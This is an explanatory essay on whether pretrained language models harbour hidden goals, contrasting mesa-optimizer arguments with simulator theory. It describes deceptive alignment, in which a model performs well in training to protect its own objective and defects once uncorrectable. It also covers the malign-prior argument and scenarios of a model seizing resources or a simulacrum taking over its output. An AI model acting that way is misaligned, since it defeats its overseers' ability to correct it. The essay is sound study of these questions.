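# Do pretrained language models have hidden goals? Inner-optimizer forecasts, simulator theory and the behavior of base models

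## What pretraining does, and what "having a goal" means

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It assigns probabilities to what comes next in a piece of text. Developers build one in stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust the weights until the network predicts a large body of existing text well. The result is a base model. Later stages, called post-training, turn the base model into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude.

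Nobody writes a goal into a base model, but some researchers in AI alignment, the field that works on making AI systems act as people intend, expected that training could produce a network with an objective of its own, because searching for good answers is a compact way to do well at many tasks. Others expected a system that can portray people with any goal but has none itself. They disagree partly about what happens inside the network and partly about the word "goal", which can mean several things when a machine writes a story about someone who wants something.

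### Predicting text, then producing it

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. It usually keeps a common word as one token and splits a rare one into several. In the lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, for example, "undoubtedly" is a single token, while "beeaaaach" is split. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and could take in at most 1,024 at once, according to *Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025).

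Given a run of tokens, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The network gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Training compares these numbers with the word that actually follows in the text, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability on that word. If the text goes on with "all", the penalty is −ln 0.44, about 0.82. If it goes on with "that", the penalty is about 2.53. The average over a stretch of *T* predictions is the log loss:

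$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is the token at position *t*, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a network with weights θ assigns. The training algorithm, gradient descent, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers *L*, then repeats this with each new batch of text.

During pretraining, the network makes each prediction from the true text, not from its own earlier predictions. If it puts most of its probability on "the" and the text reads "all", it makes the next prediction from the text up to and including "all". Jurafsky and Martin call this teacher forcing. It means that no prediction can change what the network has to predict next.

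To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again. After "all" is added to the phrase, the toy network gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The process repeats until the program draws a token that marks the end. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can produce many continuations, so a single striking output from a base model is weak evidence of what its other outputs would look like.

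### Base models and assistants

A base model continues documents, so it answers a question only where an answer is a likely next piece of text. An earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) reprints an example from OpenAI's early work with GPT-3, its 2020 base model. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, the model continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." Another prompt asked for a French translation of "The small dog", and the model wrote that the small dog crossed the road.

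The first reply could belong to a page such as a list of classroom exercises, where one request follows another, though it looks obtuse as an answer. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave much the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that GPT-3 continues the prompt as if it were on a random webpage. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with post-training, began its answer "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

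Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, made that difference in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples. The contractors then ranked several model outputs for each prompt, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the language model wrote a whole response, the reward model scored it, and the algorithm changed the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Contractors preferred the result to plain GPT-3 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples, so a good prompt closes part of the gap without changing the weights.

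Unlike pretraining, the reinforcement-learning step scores the network on text that the network itself produced, and this difference bears on goals. Evidence from assistants therefore applies only partly to base models. The change may still be shallow in other ways. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that this training used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining, and suggests that it mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had.

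A base model can also play an assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an early method that put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, so that the most likely continuation was another helpful reply. Researchers use the same approach to get other kinds of writer. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) used a Reddit thread that ended right after the next commenter's name as the prompt, with no instructions.

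The label "base model" has become less precise, however. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes how several recent coding models get midtraining on hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents and records of AI agents at work. In its experiments, 500 billion such tokens raised a model's later scores on three tests of software repair by 3.5 to 7 points. That paper places midtraining between pretraining and post-training, whereas *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers evaluate base models, treats it as the final part of pretraining. A developer who follows the second usage can publish a "base model" that has already trained on many transcripts of goal-directed agents, so GPT-3 is a purer example of a base model than most of its successors.

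### Optimizers, and things that people optimized

The standard vocabulary for inner goals comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. Whether a system qualifies depends on this internal process, not on how it behaves.

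Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap. A human designer optimized it to hold water, and it does so reliably, but it isn't an optimizer itself because it runs no search and represents no objective. They say the same of a typical image classifier, which gradient descent has optimized to make few errors but which generally performs no optimization.

Gradient descent can, however, produce a network that runs a search. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer. They use "mesa" as the opposite of "meta" because the network is an optimizer one level below gradient descent. The term refers to the whole network and does not imply a smaller agent inside it. Three objectives need separate names. The base objective is the criterion by which training selects among possible networks, which for a base model is the log loss. The mesa-objective is the criterion that the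 mesa-optimizer uses in its own search. No programmer specifies it, and a network that runs no search has none. The behavioral objective is whatever the system appears to pursue, or more formally the objective that a perfect method of inferring goals from behavior would recover. Even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap, so a behavioral objective on its own proves little.

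A maze example shows how a mesa-objective can differ from the base objective. Suppose that training rewards an agent for reaching doors, and every door in the training mazes is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn identical rewards. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may competently head for the red objects. If it does, and it works by search, its mesa-objective was to reach red things all along, although the base objective was to reach doors. Nothing the agent did in training could have revealed this. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger went further, saying that behavior in training cannot even distinguish a network that searches from one that uses rules of thumb with the same results.

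### Simulators and simulacra

The blog Astral Codex Ten credits the pseudonymous writer Janus with the rival term "simulator" for a model like GPT-3. It explains that GPT-3 determines how a text unfolds from a given opening, much as physical law determines how events unfold from a given start. A simulator in this sense is a learned rule for continuing text, with no aim for how the text turns out. A simulacrum (plural simulacra) is a character or process that appears in the text while the rule runs. Some simulacra have goals, but others, such as a thunderstorm in a novel, do not.

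Marks and colleagues give an example in which the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic system, completes a short story. Linda hopes that her former colleague David will recommend her for a vice-president's post. David has been quietly pursuing the same post for months, so he gives her a lukewarm reference and her chances fade. To continue such a story well, the network has to keep track of Linda's desire for the recommendation to work and David's desire for it to fail, and arguably of the implied author's intentions as well. It cannot share both characters' desires, because they conflict. If the story had opened with David owing Linda his career, a glowing reference would have been the more likely continuation.

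Marks and colleagues conclude that it makes sense to talk about the goals of the characters Linda and David, but that attributing goals to the network that writes them is "fraught". Simulator theory goes further with its prediction orthogonality thesis, the claim that a predictor can simulate agents with any objective and any level of competence up to its own.

### Three claims in one sentence

Suppose someone reads the story and says the model wants David to win. They could mean that the network computes by searching, comparing possible continuations against some criterion. They could mean that the network prefers some outcomes and would favor David, or people like him, in other stories too. Or they could mean only that David, a character, has a goal. The text alone supports the claim about David but isn't evidence for or against the other two.

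None of these claims implies another. A network might search in the full sense, comparing several candidate words to find one that completes a rhyme, while aiming only for a plausible next line. It would be a mesa-optimizer, but its mesa-objective would be little more than the log loss. Preference without search is harder to picture, but Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not know whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. David can scheme through a whole novel without the network preferring anything. The latent-agent framing, which holds that a single agent with its own aims lies behind all the text a model produces, is a version of the claim about the network's preferences, so evidence about David does not support it.

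Even when these claims are separated, goals are hard to measure. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) reports that cognitive science and computer science both treat goals as cognitive states that combine with knowledge of the world to organize purposeful behavior. A common behavioral definition leaves out internal states and says that a mouse in a maze is directed at the cheese to the extent that its moves can be predicted by assuming it makes the best moves toward the cheese. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) criticizes this definition using two cases. If the maze has no cheese, every path is equally good, so a random walk counts as optimal cheese-seeking. If there is cheese, it is still unclear whether the mouse wants that piece, any piece, or to stop being hungry. The paper concludes that no objective measure of goal-directedness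 exists. This argument is persuasive against a single score for how goal-directed a system is, but less so against a test that specifies one candidate goal and one rival explanation in advance.

Behavior that suggests a hidden goal can have another explanation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a post-trained OpenAI assistant model, on navigating small grids to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. A hidden goal of collecting keys would explain this, but so would training on many puzzles in which keys matter, and the second explanation requires no goal beyond the one in the prompt.

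### Four signs of a hidden goal

A hidden goal of the kind that worried alignment researchers would combine four properties: the system searches, it favors a particular outcome, it does so across situations, and it conceals this. Each property needs its own evidence, because a system can have some without the others. A chess program, for example, searches and favors winning in every position, but it doesn't conceal its goal.

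A network performs search when it compares candidates against a criterion represented inside it. Rules of thumb can produce the same output, so evidence of search has to come from the network's internal activity.

A preference over outcomes concerns where the text ends up, so a skewed habit is not enough to show one. Jurafsky and Martin note that a model trained on sentences like "The professor said that he" may come to associate professors with men. This is a bias in content and doesn't involve an outcome. A preference would be visible if, when the usual route to an outcome was blocked, the model's text reached the same outcome another way, even though this made the text a less accurate prediction.

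A preference is stable across contexts if the network shows it in texts as different as a detective story, a tax form and a forum argument. Linda's ambitions are not stable in this sense, because they end with her story. A network with no stable preferences is goal-neutral, even if its content is biased.

Concealment is the most demanding of the four. Hubinger and colleagues use the term deceptive alignment for a model whose objective differs from the training objective and that performs well in training to keep its own. In Hubinger's example on AXRP, an agent that seeks green arrows walks to the exit of every training maze because it has worked out that training would otherwise change its objective. Once no one can correct it, it goes to the arrows instead. The equivalent for a base model would be to predict text accurately in order to protect some other aim. The model would need a preference,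 an understanding of the training process and a plan that extends beyond any single document. Concealment would also make much of the other evidence unreliable, since, as Arghal and colleagues point out, a system with misaligned goals could pass a behavioral test precisely because passing is useful to it.

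## Why some researchers expected inner optimizers

The argument for expecting inner optimizers is mostly about efficiency. Gradient descent favors whatever lowers the loss, and Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that on some tasks a network that searches for answers would do better than one that relies on rules of thumb. Their examples come mostly from games, mazes and evolution, so it is unclear how much of the argument applies to a network that predicts text.

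### Why search might pay

A program can play tic-tac-toe perfectly by following a short list of rules, without any search. But a chess game soon reaches a position that nobody has seen before, so no stored list of good moves covers it. The strongest chess and Go programs of the time therefore combined learned judgment with a hand-written tree search, which tries out moves and replies before choosing. Hubinger and colleagues think that a network trained to play chess well without the hand-written search would plausibly have to learn something like it.

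"Risks from Learned Optimization" measures the work of finding a good policy in bits. Each bit halves the set of candidates, so ten bits narrow 1,024 candidates to one. Training can do this work in advance by tuning the network's habits, or the finished network can do it by searching as it runs. A search only has to find a good answer to the case at hand, while habits have to work in every situation the network may meet.

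Search can also save space. If a network has to output the path through one long maze, a list of 1,000 left-or-right turns takes 1,000 bits, while a general path-finding procedure stays the same length however long the maze is. Because training tends to favor simple networks, Hubinger and colleagues suggest that it might produce the path-finder even if the training data contained only that maze. Search saves space only when the problem has structure that a general procedure can exploit, so it would not help a network memorize random labels.

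Their argument about people bears most directly on text. Humans often choose by weighing options against aims, so a network that predicts humans well may need machinery for representing that process, and it could then use the same machinery for its own outputs. Hubinger and colleagues add that predicting human behavior might even require a process similar to human judgment, including internal motives. The argument is more relevant to a base model like GPT-3 than to a maze-solving agent, because humans wrote nearly all of GPT-3's training data. Its weakest step is the claim that the network could reuse the machinery for itself. A network that continues the story of Linda and David has to work out what each of them would do to get the job, but it would need some further reason to apply that calculation to an aim of its own. Training on log loss would favor this only where it improves the prediction.

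Memory helps because search takes many steps. A network that can store and reuse intermediate results can run a longer calculation than one that must finish in a single pass. The paper's example is a recurrent network, which passes its internal state from one time step to the next.

Hubinger and colleagues also describe factors that make inner optimizers less likely. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it can reach a search procedure only if partial versions already improve performance. Any pressure toward a short running time also works against search, because looking up a prepared answer is faster. Their main illustration of one optimizer producing another is evolution, which selects DNA that specifies a brain only indirectly and so favors compact designs, whereas gradient descent sets every weight directly. They present the comparison only as an "evocative analogy."

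### A toy model of the trade-off

The argument about generalization has a mathematical version:

$$x^{*}=\operatorname{arg\,max}_{x}\;\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

*N* is the number of different situations in the environment, each of which needs a completely different policy. *P* is the total optimization power that training applies, in bits, which should be roughly proportional to the number of training steps. *x* is the optimization that the trained network does for itself in each situation, and *f*(*x*) is the part of *P* that training must use to build a network capable of it. The remainder, *P* − *f*(*x*), goes into tuning habits. Training has to spread this remainder over all the situations, so it is divided by *N*. *x* is not divided, because the network can direct its whole search at the situation it is in. The best amount of search, *x*\*, is the value of *x* that makes the total largest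 without *f*(*x*) exceeding *P*.

Hubinger and colleagues do not specify *f*. For example, if *f*(*x*) = *x*² and *P* = 100, setting the derivative to zero gives *f*′(*x*\*) = *N*, so *x*\* = *N*/2.

| Situations (*N*) | Best amount of search (*x*\*) | Bits per situation from habits | Total with search | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
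| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Search adds 1% to the total with two situations but doubles it with twenty, in which case all of the training effort goes into building the searcher.

*P* does not appear in the condition *f*′(*x*\*) = *N*. It only sets the maximum value of *x*, which is 10 in this example. Below that maximum, a longer training run improves the model's habits but does not add search, so the formula alone does not imply that a model trained on more text searches more.

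The smooth rise in *x*\* also depends on the choice of *f*. Suppose any search requires 50 bits before it does anything, so that *f*(*x*) = *x*² + 50 for every *x* above zero. The best amount of search then stays at zero until *N* reaches about 14, where it jumps to about 7. A fixed requirement like this is plausible, since Hubinger and colleagues note that much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance. If so, finding no search in one model would be weak evidence about whether a model trained on slightly more varied tasks uses search. Gradient descent might also fail to make the jump, since it moves in small steps.

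### Does predicting text favor search?

Whether text is a diverse environment in this sense depends on what one counts. Pretraining covers a vast number of documents, nearly all different, so *N* is enormous if one counts documents. But most documents share spelling, grammar and many facts, so a habit learned on one page of English works on the next. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that *N* is somewhat vague, because an environment can be uniform at one level of description and varied at another. They suggest holding it constant at every level but one.

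For text, that would make *N* small for grammar and large for tasks like chess games, proofs and logic puzzles, where each case is new but one procedure handles them all. So the toy model gives some reason to expect search on tasks like these, but much less reason to expect a single search directing everything a base model writes.

A base model can also do only a limited amount of computation for each token. GPT-3 is a transformer, a type of network with a fixed stack of layers, and it does the same amount of computation whether the next word is "the" or the winning move in a chess problem. Another footnote in the paper accounts for this by giving *x* a maximum, since the network has limited computing power when it runs. Suppose the maximum is 2 in the worked example with *N* = 20. Training then puts 4 bits into the searcher and 96 into habits, so in each situation 4.8 bits come from habits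 and 2 from search. Some search is still worthwhile, but a network that would have relied entirely on search without the limit now relies mostly on habits.

Transformers can reuse calculations they made at earlier tokens, but they must still produce each prediction within the same number of sequential steps. When a model generates text, it can get around this limit by writing down intermediate steps and reading them back. Pretraining doesn't directly reward this, because the network is always continuing text that other people wrote. Hubinger and colleagues make a related conjecture, which they call speculative, that the shallowest circuit able to solve a problem is never a mesa-optimizer. A trained transformer isn't the shallowest possible circuit for any problem, but its limited depth also works against mesa-optimization.

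### From search to a separate objective

A search serves a hidden goal only if its objective differs from the log loss. The maze with red doors showed how training can allow such a difference, and Hubinger and colleagues add that a substitute objective can take less computation to pursue. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to reason that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain would much more quickly decide to avoid stubbing its toe. A network might likewise do better by pursuing several simple objectives that usually accompany low loss than by pursuing low loss directly.

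This argument is less convincing for a model trained on text than for a robot that receives an occasional reward, because pretraining scores every token. If the network had a substitute objective that favored some outcome over the likely continuation, it would predict less accurately wherever the two conflicted in the training text, and training would push against the objective each time. The objective could survive if such conflicts were rare, or if the network met the demanding conditions for deceptive alignment and suppressed the objective during training.

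Hubinger and colleagues concentrated on reinforcement learning and made no forecast about base models. They thought optimization could in principle arise in any sufficiently expressive learned system, but expected it mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They said their toy model makes "many questionable simplifying assumptions". They were definite that "current ML systems do not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers", but regarded it as unknown whether future systems might.

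*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) recalls Hubinger's estimates from early 2024 of the chance that different kinds of training would become a catastrophic problem: 5–10% for scaling up pretrained models alone, 10–15% for reinforcement learning that inadvertently selects misaligned characters, and 20–25% for reinforcement learning on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods. He describes the last of these as the threat that he and his coauthors wrote about in 2019. By 2025 he had lowered the pretraining estimate to 1–5%, because models trained only to predict had remained predictors through substantial scaling. These estimates are for catastrophe, not for whether a base model has some hidden preference, which might be mild.

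### GPT-3 and the cheese poem

GPT-3 moved the discussion from agents in mazes to text prediction. In 2020 John Maxwell, a writer on AI alignment, argued that next-token training could reward a network for looking ahead. His example is a poem about cheeses whose first two lines end in "white" and "night", and whose third begins "Cheddar is". Hardly anything rhymes with "orange", which seems the obvious next word, so the poem uses "marigold" and ends the fourth line in "old". A network that considered how the fourth line could end would give "marigold" a higher probability than one that considered only the next word. Gradient descent would then strengthen the calculation behind the better prediction.

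Maxwell modeled that calculation on beam search, a standard procedure that extends several candidate continuations at once, multiplies the probabilities of their words and keeps the best few. Suppose "orange" has a probability of 0.5 and its best following line 0.1, while "marigold" has 0.2 and its best following line 0.4. The products are 0.05 and 0.08, so "marigold" ranks higher. He thought that a transformer could learn beam search more easily than most search methods because it needs few sequential steps. The training text might include chess problems that ask for a forced win in six moves, and he worried that a network that learned to search for the winning moves might also use that ability to make plans nobody had requested.

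He was less sure how often this kind of search helps predict text. The network could also learn to avoid "orange" from a rule of thumb about which words are easy to rhyme, without comparing alternatives.

In the comments, Maxwell wrote that GPT-3 could follow a plot but could not plan a satisfying ending. He suspected that GPT-4 would either share this weakness or develop an internal ability to plan ahead that was general enough for many kinds of writing, and he did not know which was more likely. His forecast leaves out a third possibility, that a model learns from thousands of stories how endings usually resolve a plot. A good ending would therefore not show that the model had searched for it. OpenAI also released GPT-4 to the public as a post-trained assistant, so its stories are poor evidence about base models.

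Maxwell proposed a more discriminating experiment, in which a researcher would add external beam search to a model and measure whether the combination predicted real text better than the model alone. He recommended using GPT-2 because GPT-3 might already be looking ahead internally and so gain nothing from the added search.

One reply to Maxwell gave another reason why predicting later text might not help a network predict the next token. It argued that text, like weather, can be predicted very well over a short range but hardly better than by guesswork at several times that range. People write the rest of a text because it will tell readers something they could not have extrapolated from the beginning. The text also doesn't establish for certain who is writing, since even a byline may be false. After a few tokens, the predicted continuation has almost certainly diverged from the real one,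 so it provides little useful information. This argument is strong for ordinary prose over long distances, but weaker for a forced sequence of chess moves or for the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the next word.

Another commenter pointed out that an optimal predictor has nothing to gain from lookahead. Let *c* be the text so far, *w* a candidate for the next token and *y* a possible continuation after it. Adding up the probabilities of all the continuations that begin with *w* gives

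$$\sum_{y} p(w\mid c)\,p(y\mid c,w)=p(w\mid c)$$

because the probabilities of *y* once *w* is fixed sum to 1. The predictor ends up with the number it started from. Beam search gives a different answer in the cheese example only because it keeps the best continuations and drops the rest, and if the original probabilities were correct, this makes them worse.

Maxwell answered that real networks are never optimal, least of all partway through training, when they might develop a habit of looking ahead. The commenter had allowed that a network might approximate lookahead to arrive at the right probability, so the two disagreed less than the exchange suggests. The equation rules out any benefit from adding lookahead to a perfect prediction, but it doesn't show how a network computes a good one, and only measurements inside the network can settle that.

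Even a network whose objective was exactly next-token prediction could be dangerous in principle. In one scenario from these discussions, a superintelligent successor to GPT-3 seizes resources to predict better. But the plan would have to form within the computation for a single token, and pretraining doesn't reward influencing later text, because that text is already fixed. One participant called a hidden planning process the most obvious risk of such systems, but thought it was unlikely to arise in the next few versions, and possibly unlikely ever to arise.

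### Looser definitions, and what GPT-3 held back

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, questioned in 2021 whether search was the right thing to look for. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without comparing plans, and a network that had memorized enough effective moves could also steer toward an outcome without comparing them. Demski called this mesa-control. Other definitions he considered depend on whether a system represents an objective explicitly, or on whether it competently pursues a different objective when the context changes.

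These definitions cover more systems but weaken the original argument. In that argument, a network could be good at pursuing an objective that training had never rewarded because it could search for ways to achieve it. Without search, as Demski acknowledged, it is hard to see why a network would have memorized effective strategies for such an objective.

Demski also thought GPT-3 was almost certainly "hiding its intelligence" in small ways. If a prompt contains spelling mistakes, GPT-3 continues with more of them, and Demski expected the same to some extent with mistakes in reasoning. To test this, he proposed training one model to predict upvotes on question-and-answer sites, then using its scores to train GPT-3 to give better answers. If the answers hardly improved, GPT-3 had not been hiding much. If they improved a lot, and especially if they surpassed the answers people had written on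 those sites, he would count that as significant evidence of a kind of inner optimizer.

The spelling example suggests why that inference is doubtful. An accurate predictor should continue misspelled text with more misspellings because such documents usually contain more of them, and it can do this without wanting to conceal anything. Demski himself said that hidden information doesn't imply inner optimization. He noted that an image classifier contains more information about pictures than its labels reveal, and said he had no idea whether GPT-3 searched internally.

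OpenAI's InstructGPT work, published the following year, was close to Demski's experiment but used contractors' rankings instead of upvotes. Contractors greatly preferred the new answers to GPT-3's. This is at least a moderate success on Demski's scale, but we would expect the same result if the original model had just been predicting mediocre webpages. The experiment measures how much ability a base model leaves unused but provides little evidence about why.

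Demski also argued that deception might be present before training begins. Some versions of the lottery ticket hypothesis hold that a large network with random weights already contains smaller networks suited to the task, and that training mostly selects among them. The large network might also contain a smaller one suited to a different task, which requires the same behavior on every training example but malign behavior elsewhere. If such a network exists at the start, nothing in ordinary training would remove it.

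Demski devised this argument to show that the hypothesis led to a silly conclusion, then became less sure the conclusion was silly. A commenter objected that harmless smaller networks might outnumber the malign one, or that the imagined training might create the malign behavior instead of finding it. Demski's argument applies to any large network, so it offers no special reason to suspect a language model.

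### Agents inside an ideal predictor

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had reached the idea of hidden agents by a different route in 2016. He considered an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power that treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of its data. It starts from the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, which gives a program ℓ bits long a weight proportional to 2^(−ℓ). The predictor discards every program that fails to reproduce the data so far, then combines the predictions of the rest in proportion to their weights.

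Suppose people feed this predictor the bits from a camera and base economically important decisions on its forecasts. A program that predicts the bits by simulating our universe has to specify the laws of physics and the camera's location, which may take many bits because nothing in physics singles the camera out. Other short programs describe different universes, some of which contain intelligent life. If the inhabitants of one worked out that somebody was relying on a universal predictor, they could display the camera's bits at a conspicuous spot in their universe. A program that simulates their universe and reads the bits from that spot would then fit all the data. The inhabitants could show correct bits until an important decision depended on them, then switch to false ones.

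If that program were 20 bits shorter than the accurate one, it would have about a million (2²⁰) times the weight. More data of the same kind would not change this ratio, because both programs would predict all of it perfectly. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) develops the argument with worked examples.

Researchers still disagree about whether the argument succeeds. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of the debate, lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025, including one by Charlie Steiner, who accepts the conclusion in his title and adds that it is not a big deal. Other critics deny that manipulative programs would hold most of the weight. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist said the argument had never made sense to him, for a reason its critics seemed to have overlooked.

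Even if the argument about the ideal predictor were correct, it would apply poorly to a base model, because no network can simulate a universe between one token and the next, and gradient descent does not consider every program. In *Better priors as a safety problem*, Christiano extends a related concern to neural networks. Training a network also favors some explanations over others, and he considers this implicit prior "wrong" because it leads networks to generalize in ways that people would not endorse. But a network can generalize badly without containing an agent that plans.

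One part of the case for inner optimizers does apply to language models. A predictor good enough to forecast what a dangerous agent would write might have to run something very like that agent, as a critic of the hidden-goal view conceded in a later discussion. The agent would then be a simulacrum, active because the text required it, and the concern would be how capable it was and whether its influence ended with the text.

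### The alien actor

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting text can take more ability than producing it. He imagines someone making up a string of nonsense words. Inventing them takes no skill, but a mind that heard the first three and gave the actual fourth a probability of 20% would need an extraordinary understanding of the speaker. A person can also spend an hour writing a rap battle that the network has to predict on the fly. The log loss can therefore reward abilities beyond those of humans. A mind that predicted this well could play the speaker convincingly, as an actor plays a part, while being far more capable than the speaker. Yudkowsky says he is not claiming that GPTs have reached this level.

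Some people go further and picture an alien actor, a single mind unlike any human's behind all the model's human-sounding characters. They argue that a network can write a kind character without being kind, just as someone can predict the conversation in a bar without getting drunk.

The actor analogy is a good reason not to infer a network's nature from its characters, but it gives no reason to think that the actor has aims. Human actors want things because they are people with lives outside the theater, whereas the log loss rewards only accurate prediction. One critic argued that gradient descent most likely yields the simplest mechanism that produces the trained behavior, and that it would be strange if the simplest way to predict text involved calculating effects on the distant future. Anthropic's persona selection model, from 2026, also describes language models as actors or authors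 with a vast repertoire of characters, so the image is compatible with either view.

Expecting a model to develop its own goals requires an argument that planning is useful enough for training to produce it. Scott Alexander made this argument in *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022). People benefit from considering their possible actions and choosing the one that best serves their goals, and this seems to help in a broad class of situations. He concluded that gradient descent should eventually produce planning agents, though he knew of no full mesa-optimizers at the time. The argument is more persuasive for systems that act than for systems that predict. An agent can reach more destinations by planning its route, but a base model in pretraining has no influence over what comes next in the document.

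*A smart enough LLM might be deadly simply if you run it* (2023) describes how an agent might take over while a model generates text. A capable model represents many processes that could have produced the text, and some are more agentic and more aware of their situation than others. If these can influence the current token so that their own continuation becomes more likely, their influence grows with each step until one coherent agent controls the output. The forecast concerns a simulacrum that becomes dominant during a long run, so it does not require the network to have a goal before generation begins.

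### Predictions and possibilities

Of these authors, only Hubinger gave a numerical estimate of the danger from pretraining alone, and it never exceeded 10%. Christiano's argument for manipulation by hidden agents applied to an ideal predictor that nobody can build. Demski's near certainty about GPT-3 concerned withheld ability rather than a goal. Alexander expected planning agents eventually but didn't say that text prediction would produce them. The others described incentives or possibilities. A base model with no hidden goal would therefore contradict few of these forecasts outright, though it would count against the arguments in proportion to how strongly they applied to text. Where an author proposed no test, the last column of the table gives the sign implied by the argument.

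| Author and date | Kind of system | Confidence | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2016 | Ideal predictor using the universal prior | Argued that its output may be manipulated; no probability | Accurate forecasts until one that matters |
| Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 | Advanced future systems, mainly from reinforcement learning | Possible; likelihood unknown | Competent pursuit of a different objective in a new environment |
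| Maxwell, 2020 | GPT-3 and GPT-4 | An incentive for lookahead exists; its frequency is unclear | Satisfying story endings; no gain from adding beam search |
| Demski, 2021 | GPT-3 | Almost certain of withheld ability; undecided about search | Much better answers after modest further training |
| Alexander, 2022 | Future systems trained by gradient descent | Expected planning agents eventually | Perhaps unusual speed or adaptability, perhaps nothing |
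| Yudkowsky, 2023 | Predictors far more capable than the people they predict | Possible in principle; no claim that GPTs have reached this level | Good predictions of words that seem arbitrary |
| *A smart enough LLM might be deadly simply if you run it*, 2023 | A very capable model generating text for a long time | Possible | Output that one coherent agent increasingly controls |
| Hubinger, early 2024 and 2025 | Pretrained models at larger scale | 5–10%, later 1–5%, for a catastrophic problem | A coherent misaligned agent after pretraining alone |

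## What simulator theory expected instead

Simulator theory starts from the same training process as the inner-optimizer forecasts, but predicts that it will produce a system with no preference about how a text turns out. Janus set out the theory in a September 2022 essay, after using GPT-3 extensively and generating single texts that ran to hundreds of pages. Earlier writers on alignment had sorted future AI systems into agents that pursue goals, oracles that answer questions truthfully, genies that carry out commands and tools that do one task. GPT-3 could imitate any of these types, but Janus argued that it did not belong to any of them.

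### Why prediction should leave no preference behind

Reinforcement learning rewards a chess program for moves that lead to wins, so the program learns to choose moves for their effects. In pretraining, a network never generates text, so its outputs have no consequences that training could reward. Janus concluded that there was no reason to expect the network to form preferences about consequences.

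Janus's essay contrasts pretraining with the training of a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and a second is trained to tell them from real ones. The first network learns from its own samples, so it has some choice over what it draws. One such network always drew anime characters in poses that hid their hands. Hands are hard to draw convincingly, so hiding them made the images harder to tell from real ones. Janus suggested that a text version might steer conversations away from topics that would expose it as a machine, and was willing to call such a system an agent that wants to play its role accurately. A network in pretraining can't avoid hard subjects, because it has to predict whatever token comes next in the document.

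Log loss also scores each prediction separately. The pseudonymous writer porby, whose *FAQ* (2023) on "goal agnosticism" develops the theory, considers a network that makes an early prediction less accurate in order to make later ones easier, perhaps by favoring a word that carries a hidden hint. This raises the loss on the early token. It can't lower the loss on later tokens, because in training the network predicts them from the true text, not from its own earlier predictions. Gradient descent therefore discourages the trick. If training instead let the network write a whole passage and then counted its correct predictions, the same trick could improve its score.

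The separation isn't perfect. A transformer reuses calculations from earlier tokens, so training also adjusts the calculation at one token to help predict later ones, as Janus acknowledged in a footnote. A network may therefore prepare internally for a later word, but training doesn't reward it for changing that word. This reuse is a reason to expect some lookahead, but not a preference about outcomes.

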